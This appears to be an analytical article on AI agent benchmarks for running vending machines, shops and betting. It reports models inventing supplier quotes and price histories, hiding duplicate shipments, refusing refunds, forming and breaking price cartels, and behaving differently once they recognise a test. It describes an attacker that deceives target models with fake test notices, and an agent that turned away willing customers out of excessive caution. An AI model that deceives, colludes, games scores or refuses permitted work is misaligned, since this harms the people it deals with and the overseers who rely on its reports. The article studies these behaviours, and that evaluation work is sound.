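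Andon Labs estimates that merely good play would earn $63,000 a year, or $173 a day. That is a little more than twelve products as profitable as the drink would earn together. The machine in the 2025 version had twelve slots, so the figure seems plausible. But it is the designers' own estimate, and the only human result they published in 2025 came from one person who played the first version for five hours.

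Current models are far below it. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon was leading by mid-November 2026, according to *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026), an article by the Chinese AI news outlet 新智元. The other scores below come from the same article and from Andon Labs.

| Model | Average final balance | Share of $63,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon | $16,484 | 26% |
| GPT-6 Astra | $15,515 | 25% |
| GPT-6 Sol | $14,428 | 23% |
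| Claude Opus 5 | $11,182 | 18% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | $9,628 | 15% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | $5,422 | 9% |

Better buying, stocking and pricing alone could close the gap, so a new record is not in itself a reason to suspect an exploit. Andon Labs fits a straight line through successive record scores and finds a gain of $822 a month. At that rate, the record would take nearly five more years to reach $63,000. A sudden jump past that figure would be a good reason to read the traces. The figure doesn't help detect smaller exploits, because a model that runs the business only moderately well but gets free goods could finish with $20,000 and appear to have legitimately beaten today's best score.

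### The model that remembered the paper

An agent that has already read about the sales model doesn't need to work out its form. During its run, Claude Fable 5.2 recalled from the paper that every product had a price elasticity, a reference price and base sales, but it still finished only 12th. 新智元 reports the recall, citing a post by Andon Labs that also said the model recognized that it was being tested.

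The recall shows that at least one model knows the published design. Readers of the leaderboard can no longer assume that an agent discovered the customers' behaviour by watching its own sales. Other models may know the paper just as well without mentioning it, so searching traces for such remarks would give only a minimum count of the models that know it.

This account contains no evidence that Fable 5.2 used what it remembered to set its prices. The paper explains how the calculation works but doesn't list the stored numbers for any product, so an agent that has memorized the paper still has to try out prices. It mainly gains confidence about which trials to run.

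The low rank is weak evidence that knowing the customers' equation was useless, because the model had other problems. It had trouble keeping track of things, placed orders too small to qualify for wholesale prices, bargained weakly and paid 40% more than necessary. At that markup, the drink would cost $1.12 instead of $0.80, and the best possible profit would fall from $12.03 to $9.19 a day. That loss is about 85 times what the agent gains by charging the exact best price instead of the reference price. A model that knows the equation can therefore still do badly by overpaying its suppliers.

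Fable 5.2 earned 78% more than its predecessor, Fable 5.1, but the two models probably differ in many ways besides recall of the published sales formula. Andon Labs could measure the effect of that recall by running the same model with a changed formula. If the model had been relying on the published one, its profits should fall by more than those of a model that learns from its own sales.

Recognising the test may even have hurt Fable 5.2's result. The model treated a supplier's bankruptcy as a trap and customers' complaints as test questions. It was partly right, since Andon Labs says publicly that suppliers may cheat or go out of business and that customers may demand refunds. According to 新智元, Andon Labs thought the model's reluctance to take risks explained only part of its poor result. Still, an agent that orders cautiously because it expects a trick may order differently in a real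 shop, so the benchmark could underestimate it.

### Customers in other retail simulations

Several retail simulations from 2026 give their customers more realistic behaviour. *AutoVend* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the most detailed account. Its agent runs 20 vending machines for 180 days, starting with 40,000 yuan. *AutoVend* bases its customers on six months of sales records from 99 real machines, which had sold 220,128 items.

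In AutoVend, each product has an appeal that depends on its popularity, its price, the weather and how well stocked the machine looks. Customers choose among the products in proportion to their appeal, or buy nothing, which has a fixed appeal. This adds substitution between products, which Vending-Bench's published steps leave out. Suppose a machine holds two equally appealing products and customers buy 2.5 of each per day, while buying nothing has as much appeal as both products together. With an elasticity of 3, a 10% price cut on the first product raises its sales to about 3.1 and lowers the other's to about 2.3. A third of the first product's gain comes from the second product's sales. An agent that tested each price separately, as in the two-week trial above, would overestimate the benefit of a price cut.

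Demand in AutoVend also has good and bad spells that carry over from one day to the next, so a few strong days after a price change may be luck. The agent cannot see the elasticities, which range from 2.4 to 3.5 depending on the type of site.

Shi and colleagues compared simulated sales with eight weeks of real sales that they had not used to set the simulation's numbers. Total simulated sales came within 0.7% of the real total. The simulation's weekly predictions for individual machines were off by about 47% of sales on average, compared with 56% for a forecast that repeated each machine's recent average. These checks covered how much customers bought and which products they chose, but not how they responded to prices. The researchers picked the elasticities themselves and describe the price response as "unvalidated by design". Success in AutoVend is therefore little better evidence that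 a pricing strategy would work at a real machine than success in Vending-Bench.

The results also suggest that good pricing is not enough. Claude Sonnet 5.5 came closest to the best prices for the goods it stocked, losing only about 1.3 yuan of potential profit per machine per day to pricing errors. GPT-6.1 Sol lost about 30 yuan this way but finished with three times Sonnet's assets, partly because it chose better products and kept its machines fuller. It was the only one of five models to beat a simple program that restocked by fixed rules and adjusted prices through small trials. That program used only information the agents could see, so ordinary business analysis was enough to beat most of them.

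*RetailBench* (2026) simulates a supermarket in which prices, product selection, customer feedback, outside events and cash flow affect one another over time. It is based on real data and includes customer reviews and news, both of which the paper says Vending-Bench lacks. Reviews could give customers some of the memory they lack in Vending-Bench, if poor service reduces later sales.

*E-Commerce Bench* (2026) gives an agent an online shop to run for a year, with products, suppliers and a calendar taken from a real shopping platform. A fixed demand model determines both purchases and returns, so a product that sells well earns less if customers send it back. The bigger change is to the suppliers. Fixed code decides every price and concession, and a language model only puts the decisions into words, which should make it much harder to talk a supplier down to zero. GPT-5.6 Sol earned the most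 of 18 models, ending with about 14 times its starting money, but it ranked 16th at avoiding fraud.

All these customers still follow rules their designers wrote, and some are easier to look up than Vending-Bench's. Shi and colleagues list RetailBench and E-Commerce Bench as open source and plan to release AutoVend too. A model trained on AutoVend's published code could memorize the elasticities instead of running price trials to find them.

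## Vending-Bench: suppliers and rivals that can be deceived

An agent in Vending-Bench can gain far more by buying stock cheaply than by fine-tuning its selling prices. Its suppliers are played by language models and negotiate in ordinary emails, so the agent can bargain over anything a human buyer could, and it can also make false claims.

Andon Labs made the suppliers harder to deal with in version 2, using lessons from its real vending machines. Honest suppliers now try to charge as much as they can, so an agent that accepts the first quote overpays. Dishonest ones quote unreasonable prices or attract a buyer with one offer and then substitute a worse one. Even a trusted supplier can deliver late or go out of business.

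The simulated suppliers and rivals can cheat the agent but have few defences against being cheated by it. The published design describes no way for a supplier to check a competing supplier's prices, sue over an unpaid bill or warn other suppliers about a customer.

### Telling a lie from a mistake

Models often misremember prices, so a false figure in an email may be a mistake rather than a lie. Andon Labs counts it as a lie only if the true figure was in the model's context window (the text available to it as it writes) or the model's recorded reasoning shows that it made the number up on purpose.

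The rule probably misses some lies. During a year-long run, older text drops out of the context window. If the true price is no longer there, the rule counts an invented price as a mistake unless the model's reasoning shows that it made the price up, so a model that writes down less of its reasoning may look more honest. The rule also works better for prices than for promises, because a model may never write down that it doesn't intend to keep its word. Andon Labs stated the rule in September 2026 and may not have applied it to models it tested earlier that year.

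### How a lie becomes profit

The most common lie is an invented quote. In one of the September tests, Claude Opus 5.5 was paying its supplier $1.35 per soda but told a competing supplier that it paid $1.00, a price its own supplier had refused. The competing supplier matched the fake quote. A machine that sells ten sodas a day would save about $1,280 a year at the lower price. A real wholesaler could ask to see an invoice, though many wouldn't bother for a small order.

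In another run, Opus 5.5 invented a price history. It estimated that its supplier charged about 1.2 times a benchmark price for each product, and it decided to ask for 0.95 times the benchmark. It then told a new supplier that its previous distributor had charged roughly those lower prices for months, although it had dealt with that distributor for only about three weeks. The prices it quoted were all between 78% and 80% of what it had actually paid.

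Andon Labs caught two other models lying to suppliers about competitors' prices that month. Grok 4.7 told a supplier that another wholesaler charged $2.45 for soft drinks, but the real price was $2.55. GPT-6 Sol falsely claimed that its current supplier had quoted $23.99, the first time Andon Labs had seen a GPT model lie to a supplier.

False promises work because a dishonest customer's reputation doesn't spread. Claude World, a website about Anthropic's models, describes how Claude Opus 4.6 got a 40% discount from a supplier in February 2026 by claiming to be a loyal customer that bought more than 500 units a month from that supplier alone. It had been buying from competitors too, and it placed only one more order with that supplier. On an order of 500 units at $1 each, the discount would save $200, so using it only once adds little to a year's profit.

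GPT-6 Sol kept deliveries that suppliers had never charged it for and sold stock it had promised to withdraw. Grok 4.7 wrote a policy of hiding duplicate shipments into its notes. A written policy can lead to repeated deception, because an agent can reread its notes after the original events have dropped out of its context window. If a supplier sends a $300 order twice, the agent gets $300 of free stock. A real wholesaler that found the error in its accounts could bill the agent and, if necessary, sue.

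Customers have even less power than suppliers, since nothing in the published sales steps keeps them away after a refund goes unpaid. In its review of the year, Opus 4.6 listed "refund avoidance" as a success that had saved hundreds of dollars. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 5 refunded only $8.54 over six competitive games that summer. In one game, it reasoned that ignoring customers' emails would save money and tokens because there was no clear penalty. Opus 5.5 and Grok 4.7 also refused refunds.

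Paying refunds would have cost Opus 5 little. Its rival GPT-5.6 Sol paid $655 in refunds and still won. TechFeed, a Japanese technology news site, reports that GPT-5.6 Sol finished with roughly $7,400. If the refund total covers the same six games, GPT-5.6 Sol paid about $109 a game, or 1.5% of what it finished with.

### Price cartels in the Arena

These games took place in Vending-Bench Arena, where several agents run vending machines at the same location. The agents can email one another, trade and send money, but Andon Labs scores each on its own balance. TechFeed reports that in the July 2026 round, the agents knew their rivals were AIs but not which model ran which machine, because the agents had human pseudonyms.

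Arena customers almost always choose the cheapest option, according to Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026), so rivals have a strong reason to fix prices. Suppose two machines sell the drink from the previous section, which costs $0.80. If competition drives the price down to $1.00, customers buy 17.5 drinks a day and the machines share a daily profit of $3.50. If both agents agree to charge $2.07, they share $12.03 a day. But an agent that quietly cuts its price to $2.00 takes all the customers and earns $12.00 a day until the other responds.

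The models discovered that they could make agreements with rivals and then break them. According to Claude World, Opus 4.6 recruited all three of its rivals into a price-fixing cartel. Opus 5 proposed or joined cartels in all six of its games. It also broke 11 truces, compared with two by GPT-5.6 Sol and one by Moonshot AI's Kimi K3. Agents could report one another to management, but TechRepublic notes that every report got the same automatic reply and nobody intervened.

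In Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026), Claude Fable 5 was the only model to start a cartel in five Arena games. In further business simulations, it formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs, compared with 4 of 12 for Claude Opus 4.8. With so few runs, even if the two models were equally likely to form cartels, a gap at least this large in either direction would arise by chance about one time in ten. Fable 5 also sent about six times as many emails to other agents, which gave it more opportunities to collude, but the share of its emails that were about coordination was also more than double Opus 4.8's.

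Models that colluded did not reliably win. Fable 5 finished behind both Opus 4.8, which accepted invitations to collude, and GPT-5.5, which never did. Opus 5 lost to GPT-5.6 Sol. In September, Opus 5.5 considered and rejected collusion about thirty times and finished with $8,094, slightly ahead of Grok 4.7's $7,930 but well behind GPT-6 Sol's $10,530. If a cartel holds, all its members earn more, so their balances can rise without their ranks changing. An agent's Arena balance therefore depends partly on its rivals, which makes balances hard to compare between line-ups.

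### How much of the score comes from deception

In the solo version of the benchmark, the models' conduct does not correspond closely to their scores. The balances below come from Andon Labs and its September leaderboard.

| Model | Reported conduct towards suppliers | Average final balance |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | Never lied | $15,515 |
| GPT-6 Sol | Lied about a quote, kept unpaid goods | $14,428 |
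| Claude Opus 5 | Invented quotes | $11,182 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Negotiated deceptively | $10,937 |
| Grok 4.7 | Invented quotes, hid duplicate shipments | $10,537 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Invented quotes and a price history | $9,235 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Invented quotes, lied about exclusivity | $8,018 |
| GPT-5.5 | Quoted prices accurately | $7,524 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | No deception found | Outside the top ten, so below $7,343 |

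Opus 4.8 is the best evidence that honesty lowers scores, though other weaknesses may also explain its result. When Andon Labs tested it in May 2026, it scored much lower than Opus 4.7 and showed none of that model's deception, although it still fixed prices in the Arena. It also sent about thirty times as much money to fraudulent wholesalers as Opus 4.7 had, including more than $9,000 for a "membership" in a single run. It often left the machine mostly empty, and it rewrote the same strategy document about a hundred times per run. Limiting how much it reasoned improved its score considerably, perhaps because it then filled its context window less often and forgot less.

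Bargaining is the only one of Opus 4.8's weaknesses that is obviously connected with honesty. Opus 4.7 talked suppliers down to about half the price that Opus 4.8 accepted. If the drink cost $1.60 instead of $0.80, the best possible daily profit would fall from $12.03 to $5.63, so worse bargaining alone could explain a large drop in profit. Opus 4.7 may have got its lower prices by lying, by persisting or by finding better suppliers, and we can't tell which from the two average prices.

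GPT-6 Astra did very well without lying, earning more than every model in the table that Andon Labs had caught deceiving suppliers. But it may simply be better at running a business, and it might have earned still more by lying. The finding that it never lied also depends on how thoroughly Andon Labs searched, because a model produces 60 to 100 million tokens (words or pieces of words) in a typical run, far more than anyone could read closely.

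The documented lies allow a rough estimate of how much lying could add to earnings. If fake quotes cut the cost of every product by a quarter, the drink in the example would earn about 16% more. A 16% gain would account for about $1,300 of Opus 5.5's balance, a fifth of the gap between it and Astra. The estimate may be too high, because it assumes honest bargaining would have won no discount, or too low, because products with thinner margins would gain more than the drink.

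A causal test would have to use the same model throughout, so Andon Labs could run one model with and without an instruction forbidding false statements to suppliers, keeping everything else the same. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) found that adding one sentence to a prompt can change a model's behaviour a great deal. In a task with a tempting shortcut, telling Claude Fable 5.2 that the task belonged to a benchmark of agent behaviour cut its cheating rate from 34% to 7%. The same sentence cut Fable 5.1's rate only from 57% to 53%.

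An instruction not to lie might make a model suspect a test and order more cautiously, as Fable 5.2 may have done, which would lower its profits for reasons unrelated to giving up lies. Researchers would therefore need to check that the model still haggled and stocked the machine as before. They could also leave its instructions unchanged and have suppliers demand proof of any rival quote. If profits then fell, the fake quotes had probably been earning money, although the demand would also weaken genuine quotes that the model couldn't document.

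Either test would take many runs. The leaderboard gives Opus 4.7's average over five runs with a margin of ±$1,181. If that is a standard error, single runs have a standard deviation of about $2,640, and detecting a $1,000 effect four times out of five would take about 110 runs under each condition. Even at GPT-6 Sol's price of $104 a run, those 220 runs would cost about $23,000. It would be cheaper to restart saved runs just before a dishonest email, replace the false price with the true one, and compare the suppliers' replies. This would measure the discount the agent got from each lie, but not what it later did with the money.

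### Would the same conduct pay in a real market?

If these lies are profitable only because the suppliers are simulated, they are simulator exploits. The models sometimes reasoned as if this were the case. Opus 4.8 justified one cartel by reasoning that the simulation let it message competitors and that the rules did not seem to forbid coordinating prices.

But real buyers also bluff about rival quotes, and real companies form cartels because cartels make money. Lying pays on average when the saving is greater than the chance of discovery multiplied by the cost of discovery. If a fake quote saves a real shop $100 a month and losing the supplier would cost it $3,000, lying pays when the monthly chance of discovery is below about 3.3%. In Vending-Bench that chance is close to zero, so lying pays almost regardless of what discovery would cost. The score also ignores anything after the final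 day, whereas a real shop owner would still need suppliers in the second year.

Invented quotes and cartels are therefore mostly misconduct that the simulation makes too safe. Keeping unpaid goods and ignoring refunds depend more on the simulation, because real suppliers keep accounts and real customers can go elsewhere. In all cases, the score probably overstates what the same agent would earn over several years. The score may still reflect the intended skill of staying coherent, since Opus 5.5 had to keep track of what it had paid to mark down a whole price list by the same proportion.

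Models also lie outside business simulations. Vals AI's *How Far Will AI Assistants Go for a Refund They Can’t Get?* (2026) describes a test in which six assistants tried to recover £350 for a train ticket after the claims deadline had passed. They could read the live web, but simulated recipients answered their messages. Fable 5.1 falsely blamed the late claim on the user's mother being ill, and Gemini 3.8 Flash invented reasons why the user couldn't complete a bank's identity checks. No profit score rewarded either lie, but both models had a goal that was hard to reach honestly.

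One defence of the models is that only the final balance counts in Vending-Bench and that bluffing is part of the game, as in poker. *Andon Labs*, a web page about the company's tests of Anthropic's models, adds that the Arena instructions for Claude Mythos Preview threatened poor performers with shutdown. Fable 5's reasoning weakens this defence, because the model described price-fixing as "unethical and illegal, even in a simulation" and later in the same run considered passing off a price agreement as "market stabilization".

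Fable 5 also refused to commit insurance fraud, even when testers tried to make it. Andon Labs speculates that its limits depended less on how harmful an act was than on how easily someone could detect it. Opus 4.8 similarly turned down one cartel because it was risky and probably against the rules. If the risk of being caught restrains these models, they might lie less to suppliers who check. Tests without penalties would then overestimate how often the models would deceive people in a well-supervised business.

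### An opponent trained on profit alone

Vending-Bench's agents come with whatever habits their developers' training has given them, so their lies cannot show whether the pursuit of profit is enough to produce deception. Wang, Politi and colleagues (2026), in *Profit is the Red Team*, tested this more directly by optimising an attacker for profit against a fixed target model. The attacker was always GPT-5.2, and the researchers changed its instructions, not the model itself. Their search worked in four steps:

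1. Start with a set of instructions for the attacker.
2. Write several variations of each.
3. Have each variation play repeatedly against the target, and record the attacker's average profit.
4. Keep the most profitable variations and repeat.

The search kept a lie only if it made money. It used no examples of attacks, and nobody judged the messages. The pairs of attackers and targets played four simple games, and in each game the attacker found a way to mislead its target.

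| Game | Rules | One tactic the search found |
|---|---|---|
| Bargaining | Split 100, with a cost of 30 each; no deal gives both players 0 | Giving a false formula that made a small share look large |
| Auction | The item is worth 30 to each; the higher sealed bid wins and pays its own price | A fake official notice that bids above 3 would count as 0 |
| Trade | The item is worth 80 to the buyer and costs the seller 40 | A fake notice that the test penalised haggling, with offers of 12 and then 18 |
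| Shared project | Each gains 70 if their contributions reach 100; otherwise both get refunds | A false warning that only the first contribution would reliably count |

If the target believed the auction notice, it would bid at most 3, so the attacker could win with a bid of 4 and keep 26. In the shared project, the attacker asked the target to pay between 90 and 100 for a benefit of 70.

The researchers then tried to protect the targets. They asked the target model to summarise its mistakes in its worst games as a few rules, and put the rules at the start of its instructions. The bargaining results show both how much the deception hurt the targets and how much the rules helped.

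| Target | Attacker's profit before search | Attacker's profit after search | Target's profit without rules | Target's profit with rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 20.50 | 65.00 | −25.00 | 7.00 |
| Qwen3-32B | 21.00 | 64.45 | −24.45 | 5.00 |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 21.50 | 57.85 | −17.85 | 1.55 |
| GLM-4.6 | 22.00 | 55.25 | −15.25 | 4.10 |
| Kimi-K2 | 21.25 | 42.40 | −2.40 | 5.70 |
| GPT-5.2 | 20.25 | 39.10 | −13.10 | 9.30 |

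After costs, a deal leaves 40 for the two players to share, and before the search the attacker got about half of that. After the search, GPT-OSS-120B accepted 5 out of 100 and lost 25, although it would have lost nothing by refusing. GPT-5.2 resisted somewhat better. The attacker's average profit minus GPT-5.2's average loss is 26 instead of 40, which suggests that about a third of its games ended without a deal.

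With the rules, all six targets made a profit on average, but none got half of an equal split. Wang and colleagues also found improvements in the other three games. These results come from replaying the same attacker against a target that had studied the attacker's tricks. They do not show whether the rules would also make the target reject fair offers from an honest partner.

The model under test was the victim in this experiment, which reverses the usual concern about Vending-Bench. The result supports the view that selection for profit can produce deception without instructions to deceive, at least when the other side is gullible. The researchers emphasise that the attacker relied mainly on bargaining tactics such as false urgency and plausible constraints, many of which would also work on people. But three of their four main examples are fake notices about the test or its software. A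 real seller would have little reason to believe that a hidden grader penalised haggling, so those lies are closer to simulator exploits.

Similar rules, such as never matching a quote without proof, could make Vending-Bench's suppliers harder to fool, but agents might then find other lies that work. Wang and colleagues reran the attacker's search on targets that already had the rules. Preliminary results suggested that most defences held, but a minority of cases needed more rounds of attack and repair.

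## Gambling and inaction under profit and rank scoring

An agent can also raise its profit or rank without deceiving anyone, by changing how much risk it takes. The risks that help depend on how evaluators turn results into a score. The gambles that improve an average over many runs differ from those that improve a rank among entrants, and if evaluators publish only the best of several runs, almost any gamble with a large prize helps. Where most activity loses money, an agent can come first by doing almost nothing.

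### Average profit and the all-in bet

Suppose an agent starts with $1,000 and plays ten rounds of a game. In each round it stakes as much as it likes, with a 60% chance of doubling the stake and a 40% chance of losing it. Every dollar staked returns $1.20 on average, so staking everything in every round maximizes the agent's expected final wealth, at about $6,200 (1.2^10 times the starting amount). But with this strategy the agent finishes with $1,024,000 if it wins all ten rounds, which has a 0.6% chance (0.6^10), and with nothing otherwise.

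Professional gamblers usually stake much less, following a rule that the Bell Labs researcher John Kelly published in 1956. The Kelly criterion maximises the expected logarithm of wealth, which also maximises its long-run growth rate. Grady, Parker and colleagues (2026), in *KellyBench*, a betting benchmark named after the rule, give the fraction of wealth to stake as

f = (rp − (1 − p)) / r

where p is the chance of winning and r is the profit per dollar staked on a winning bet. Here p is 0.6 and r is 1, so the agent should stake 20% each round. A typical game has six wins and four losses, which multiplies its wealth by 1.2^6 × 0.8^4, or about 1.22.

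| Share of wealth staked each round | Average final wealth | Wealth after six wins and four losses | Chance of finishing ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | $1,000 | $1,000 | 0% |
| 10% | $1,219 | $1,162 | 63% |
| 20% | $1,480 | $1,223 | 63% |
| 40% | $2,159 | $976 | 38% |
| 100% | $6,192 | $0 | 0.6% |

The average result keeps rising with the stake, but the typical result peaks at a stake of 20%. The formula also assumes that the agent knows its true chance of winning. If the real chance were 50%, an agent staking 20% would typically lose about 18% of its money over ten rounds, so careful bettors often stake only a fraction of the Kelly amount.

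A leaderboard that averaged five runs would show the all-in agent at zero 97% of the time. In the other 3% of cases, at least one run would reach $1,024,000 and lift the average above $200,000. If 50 developers each entered one such agent, there would be a 78% chance that at least one of them topped the leaderboard by a wide margin.

### First place and the best of ten

Rank scoring can reward a bet that loses money on average. Suppose 100 equally skilled entrants compete and only first place counts, so each has a 1% chance of winning. One entrant finds a gamble that has a 5% chance of tripling their money and otherwise loses all of it. The gamble pays back 15 cents per dollar on average, but if nobody can triple their money by ordinary play, taking it raises that entrant's chance of first place from 1% to 5%.

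The other entrants then have a reason to gamble too. If 20 of them gamble, each gambler has about a 3.2% chance of winning, and each of the 80 cautious entrants has less than 0.5%. If all 100 gamble, each has a 1% chance again, and they lose 85% of their money on average. Nobody gains by stopping alone, because a single cautious entrant wins only if all 99 gamblers fail, which happens 0.6% of the time.

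Skilled entrants have less reason to take the gamble. One with a 10% chance of winning by ordinary play would halve that chance by gambling. Under rank scoring, the incentive to gamble is therefore strongest for weak entrants and for anyone who has fallen behind and can see the standings.

Publishing the best of several runs has a similar effect even without rivals. A developer who runs the same gamble ten times has a 40% chance (1 − 0.95^10) of winning at least once. The developer would then publish a tripled stake, although the strategy loses 85% of the stake on average.

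KellyBench gives a real example of how much the best run can mislead. Grady and colleagues gave each of five models a pot of money to bet on the 2023–24 English Premier League season at real bookmakers' odds. Each model played the season five times.

| Model | Average return | Best run | Worst run |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | −7.9% | +34.1% | −32.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | −11.2% | +21.5% | −44.7% |
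| GLM-5 | −51.6% | −14.3% | −100% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | −66.0% | +33.7% | −100% |
| Kimi K2.5 | −89.6% | −77.7% | −100% |

Gemini 3.1 Pro's best run was practically level with GPT-5.4's and well ahead of Claude Opus 4.6's, but it ranked fourth of five by average return and went bankrupt at least once.

### Forecasters who exaggerate

Researchers have studied these incentives most closely in forecasting contests, where entrants state the probability of some event. A common measure is the quadratic score, 1 − (y − x)², where y is the stated probability and x is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. A forecaster who is paid this score earns most, on average, by stating their true belief, but this no longer holds when only the highest score wins a prize.

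*Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions* (Witkowski, Freeman and colleagues, 2021) gives an example with two forecasters, here called Anna and Ben. Anna thinks an event has an 80% chance of happening, and Ben thinks 90%. If both are honest, Ben's forecast is closer whenever the event happens, so Anna wins only when it doesn't. If she states 95% instead, she wins whenever the event happens, which by her own estimate raises her chance of the prize from 20% to 80%.

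In *Probability Elicitation, Scoring Rules, and Competition Among Forecasters*, Lichtendahl and Winkler (2007) modelled forecasters who care about both their score and beating a rival. They found that such forecasters should typically report probabilities closer to zero or one than their actual beliefs.

Forecasters can also stand out without exaggerating, by moving slightly away from what everyone else says. Suppose three forecasters estimate a quantity that is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. If all of them say 0.5, each wins a third of the time. If one says 0.49 instead, that forecaster wins nearly half the time by being closest to every result below 0.49, despite having no new information and giving a slightly worse forecast.

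Andrew Landgraf, who won Kaggle's 2017 contest to predict the US college basketball tournament, told Kaggle that he had modelled his competitors' likely submissions as well as the games. He then searched for the entry with the best chance of finishing in the top five, where the prizes were, rather than the most accurate one. His win does not show how much this helped, since he also needed a good model of the games.

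Strategic forecasting may do less harm to an organiser who only wants a good combined forecast than to one who wants to find the best forecaster. Witkowski and colleagues cite a theoretical result in which a simple average of strategic forecasts is more accurate than one of honest forecasts. But they point out that there are better ways to combine forecasts, which can make use of honest reports.

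### Whether language models gamble

Lee, Shin and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Language Models Develop Gambling Addiction?*, tested whether language models bet recklessly. They gave six models $100 each and a simulated slot machine. The machine paid three times the stake 30% of the time, so every bet lost 10% on average and the most profitable choice was not to play. Each bet was fixed at $10 in half the games, while in the other half the model could bet any amount from $5 to $100. They ran 19,200 games with 32 variations of the instructions.

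Depending on the model, the models went bankrupt in 0% to 3.1% of games with fixed bets and in 5% to 72% when they chose their own bets. Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, did worst, going from 0.4% to 72.3%.

Larger bets explain part of this difference, so Lee and colleagues ran a comparison with equal limits. Three models either had to stake the maximum every round or could stake anything up to it. The models that could choose still went bankrupt more often, by 7 to 45 percentage points depending on the limit. A further test on Llama-3.1-8B pointed to the moment after a loss:

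| Who sets the stake | Bankruptcy rate |
|---|---|
| The game, at $70 every round | 2% |
| The model, once, up to $70 | 5% |
| The model, again every round, up to $70 | 85% |
| The model, again every round, up to its first $100 | 80% |

The model usually stopped at the first loss when its stake was fixed, but played about 16 rounds when it could change the stake. Some of the gap comes from whether the model started playing at all, because in a related comparison it placed a bet in only 56 fixed-stake games.

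In a second task, the models chose between leaving with their money and taking one of three losing investments. Asking a model to set its own profit target raised the bankruptcy rate from about 19% to 36%. The models often raised the target during play, so it did not serve as a stopping point. Telling them to maximise their reward made no clear difference.

The experiment shows poor judgement about risk rather than exploitation of a score. These models' bets lowered their average winnings, and they had no rivals to beat and no prize for coming first. In a table of final balances, such poor judgement can look the same as a calculated gamble. All six models are small or old by the standards of late 2026, so their bankruptcy rates are weak evidence about current agents.

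In one KellyBench run, Kimi K2.5 was ruined by accident rather than by its strategy. It wrote a correct function for staking a cautious fraction of the Kelly amount, but repeated formatting errors kept it from ever using the function. It then bet about £114,000, or 98% of its remaining money, on a match between Burnley and Luton. An evaluator would have to read the trace to know that the bet was a mistake.

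Trading contests provide some evidence that risk affects rank, but not enough to show that it decided any contest. Nof1's *Exploring the Limits of Large Language Models as Quant Traders* describes Alpha Arena, in which six models each traded cryptocurrency with $10,000 of real money in October and November 2025. Each model's only goal was to maximise profit, and it could use leverage to take positions larger than its account. Qwen3 Max consistently took the largest positions, often several times those of GPT-5, and reported the most confidence in its trades. It won with $12,231, while GPT-5 came last with $4,126, according to ForkLog's *Four Out of Six AI Models Suffer Losses in Trading Tournament*.

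The arithmetic of ranking could explain that result, but so could a single lucky run by any of the six. Nof1 warned that early success could be luck and that one season was not enough to identify the best trader. It had also encouraged large positions after trading fees wiped out the gains from small, frequent trades in early tests.

The standings changed sharply during the contest. On 20 October, two days after the start, Claude Sonnet 4.5 was up 23%. Its bitcoin position was worth $68,732, more than five times its account. If bitcoin had fallen about 4% below the purchase price, the exchange would have been forced to close the position. Two weeks later, the model finished with $5,799, down 42% overall.

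HKU Business School's *Testing AI in the Real World* (2026) found no simple link between risk and profit. Ten models traded currencies and other assets for six weeks with $100,000 each. DeepSeek V3.2, which used relatively high leverage, lost the most, 15.1%, while the more careful Kimi K2.5 finished in the top three. These results are consistent with gambling raising an entrant's chance of coming first, because it also raises the chance of coming last. A fair test would repeat the contest many times and check whether heavy risk-takers finish near the top and bottom more often than other entrants.

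### When doing nothing wins

An agent that cannot find a profitable bet should not bet. The Kelly formula gives a stake of zero or less whenever the odds are unfavourable, and the bookmakers' odds in KellyBench include a margin of about 5.3%. An agent that never bet would have kept all its money and beaten every model's average.

Grady and colleagues anticipated this and required at least one bet on every day with matches, so that agents would put effort into building a prediction model. However, they allowed bets of a penny. The season had 120 such days and the real starting sum was £220, so an agent that bet a penny on each of them could lose at most £1.20, or about 0.5%, well below GPT-5.4's average loss of 7.9%.

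In one of its runs, GPT-5.4 concluded from its results that it couldn't beat the market and switched to penny bets for the rest of the season. Grady and colleagues count this as good awareness of its situation, and they are probably right, because the model had tried to predict matches and measured how well it did before drawing the correct conclusion. Another agent could reach a similar final balance by betting pennies from the first day without looking at the data, so the balance alone can't distinguish the two. The researchers also had experts in quantitative betting write a 52-point checklist for grading how sophisticated each strategy was. Claude Opus 4.6 scored highest on it with 26.5%, ahead of GPT-5.4 with 22.3%, even though GPT-5.4 lost the least money.

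The winner of Make Me a Million-Bench, in which agents start real businesses, sold nothing. According to *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* (Faisal, 2026), three models each launched five businesses on 30 November 2026, with $1,000 per business and no human help in running them. The rules banned cold calls and unsolicited emails and required agents to deliver every product within 24 hours. The results below come from the figures Andon Labs published for each business.

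| Model | Sales | Average loss | Median loss | Smallest and largest loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0 | $89 | $64 | $18, $254 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 11 | $203 | $134 | $95, $503 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 1 | $256 | $273 | $130, $311 |

Astra's losses alone do not show whether it held back on purpose. Andon Labs, quoted by Faisal, thinks it did and says Astra won by "calculating that doing nothing was the most profitable strategy". An agent that did nothing would have lost $0 and beaten all three models, but Astra spent $65 per business on advertising, which accounts for nearly three quarters of its losses, and asked for human help 21 times. It also read the delivery rule so strictly that it turned away willing customers, including a Santa actor who was available in time. Some of its inactivity therefore looks more like excessive caution than a calculation about profit.

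Fable showed more of the skill the benchmark is meant to measure. It took $698 of the $826 that customers spent, but came second because its advertising cost more than it brought in. About 1.7% of the people who clicked on its advertisements bought something, compared with roughly 4% for a typical human-run business. At the human rate, the same clicks would have brought in about $940 more and cut its total loss from $1,013 to about $70, assuming the extra orders cost nothing to fill. Fable would then have finished well ahead of Astra but still behind an agent that did nothing.

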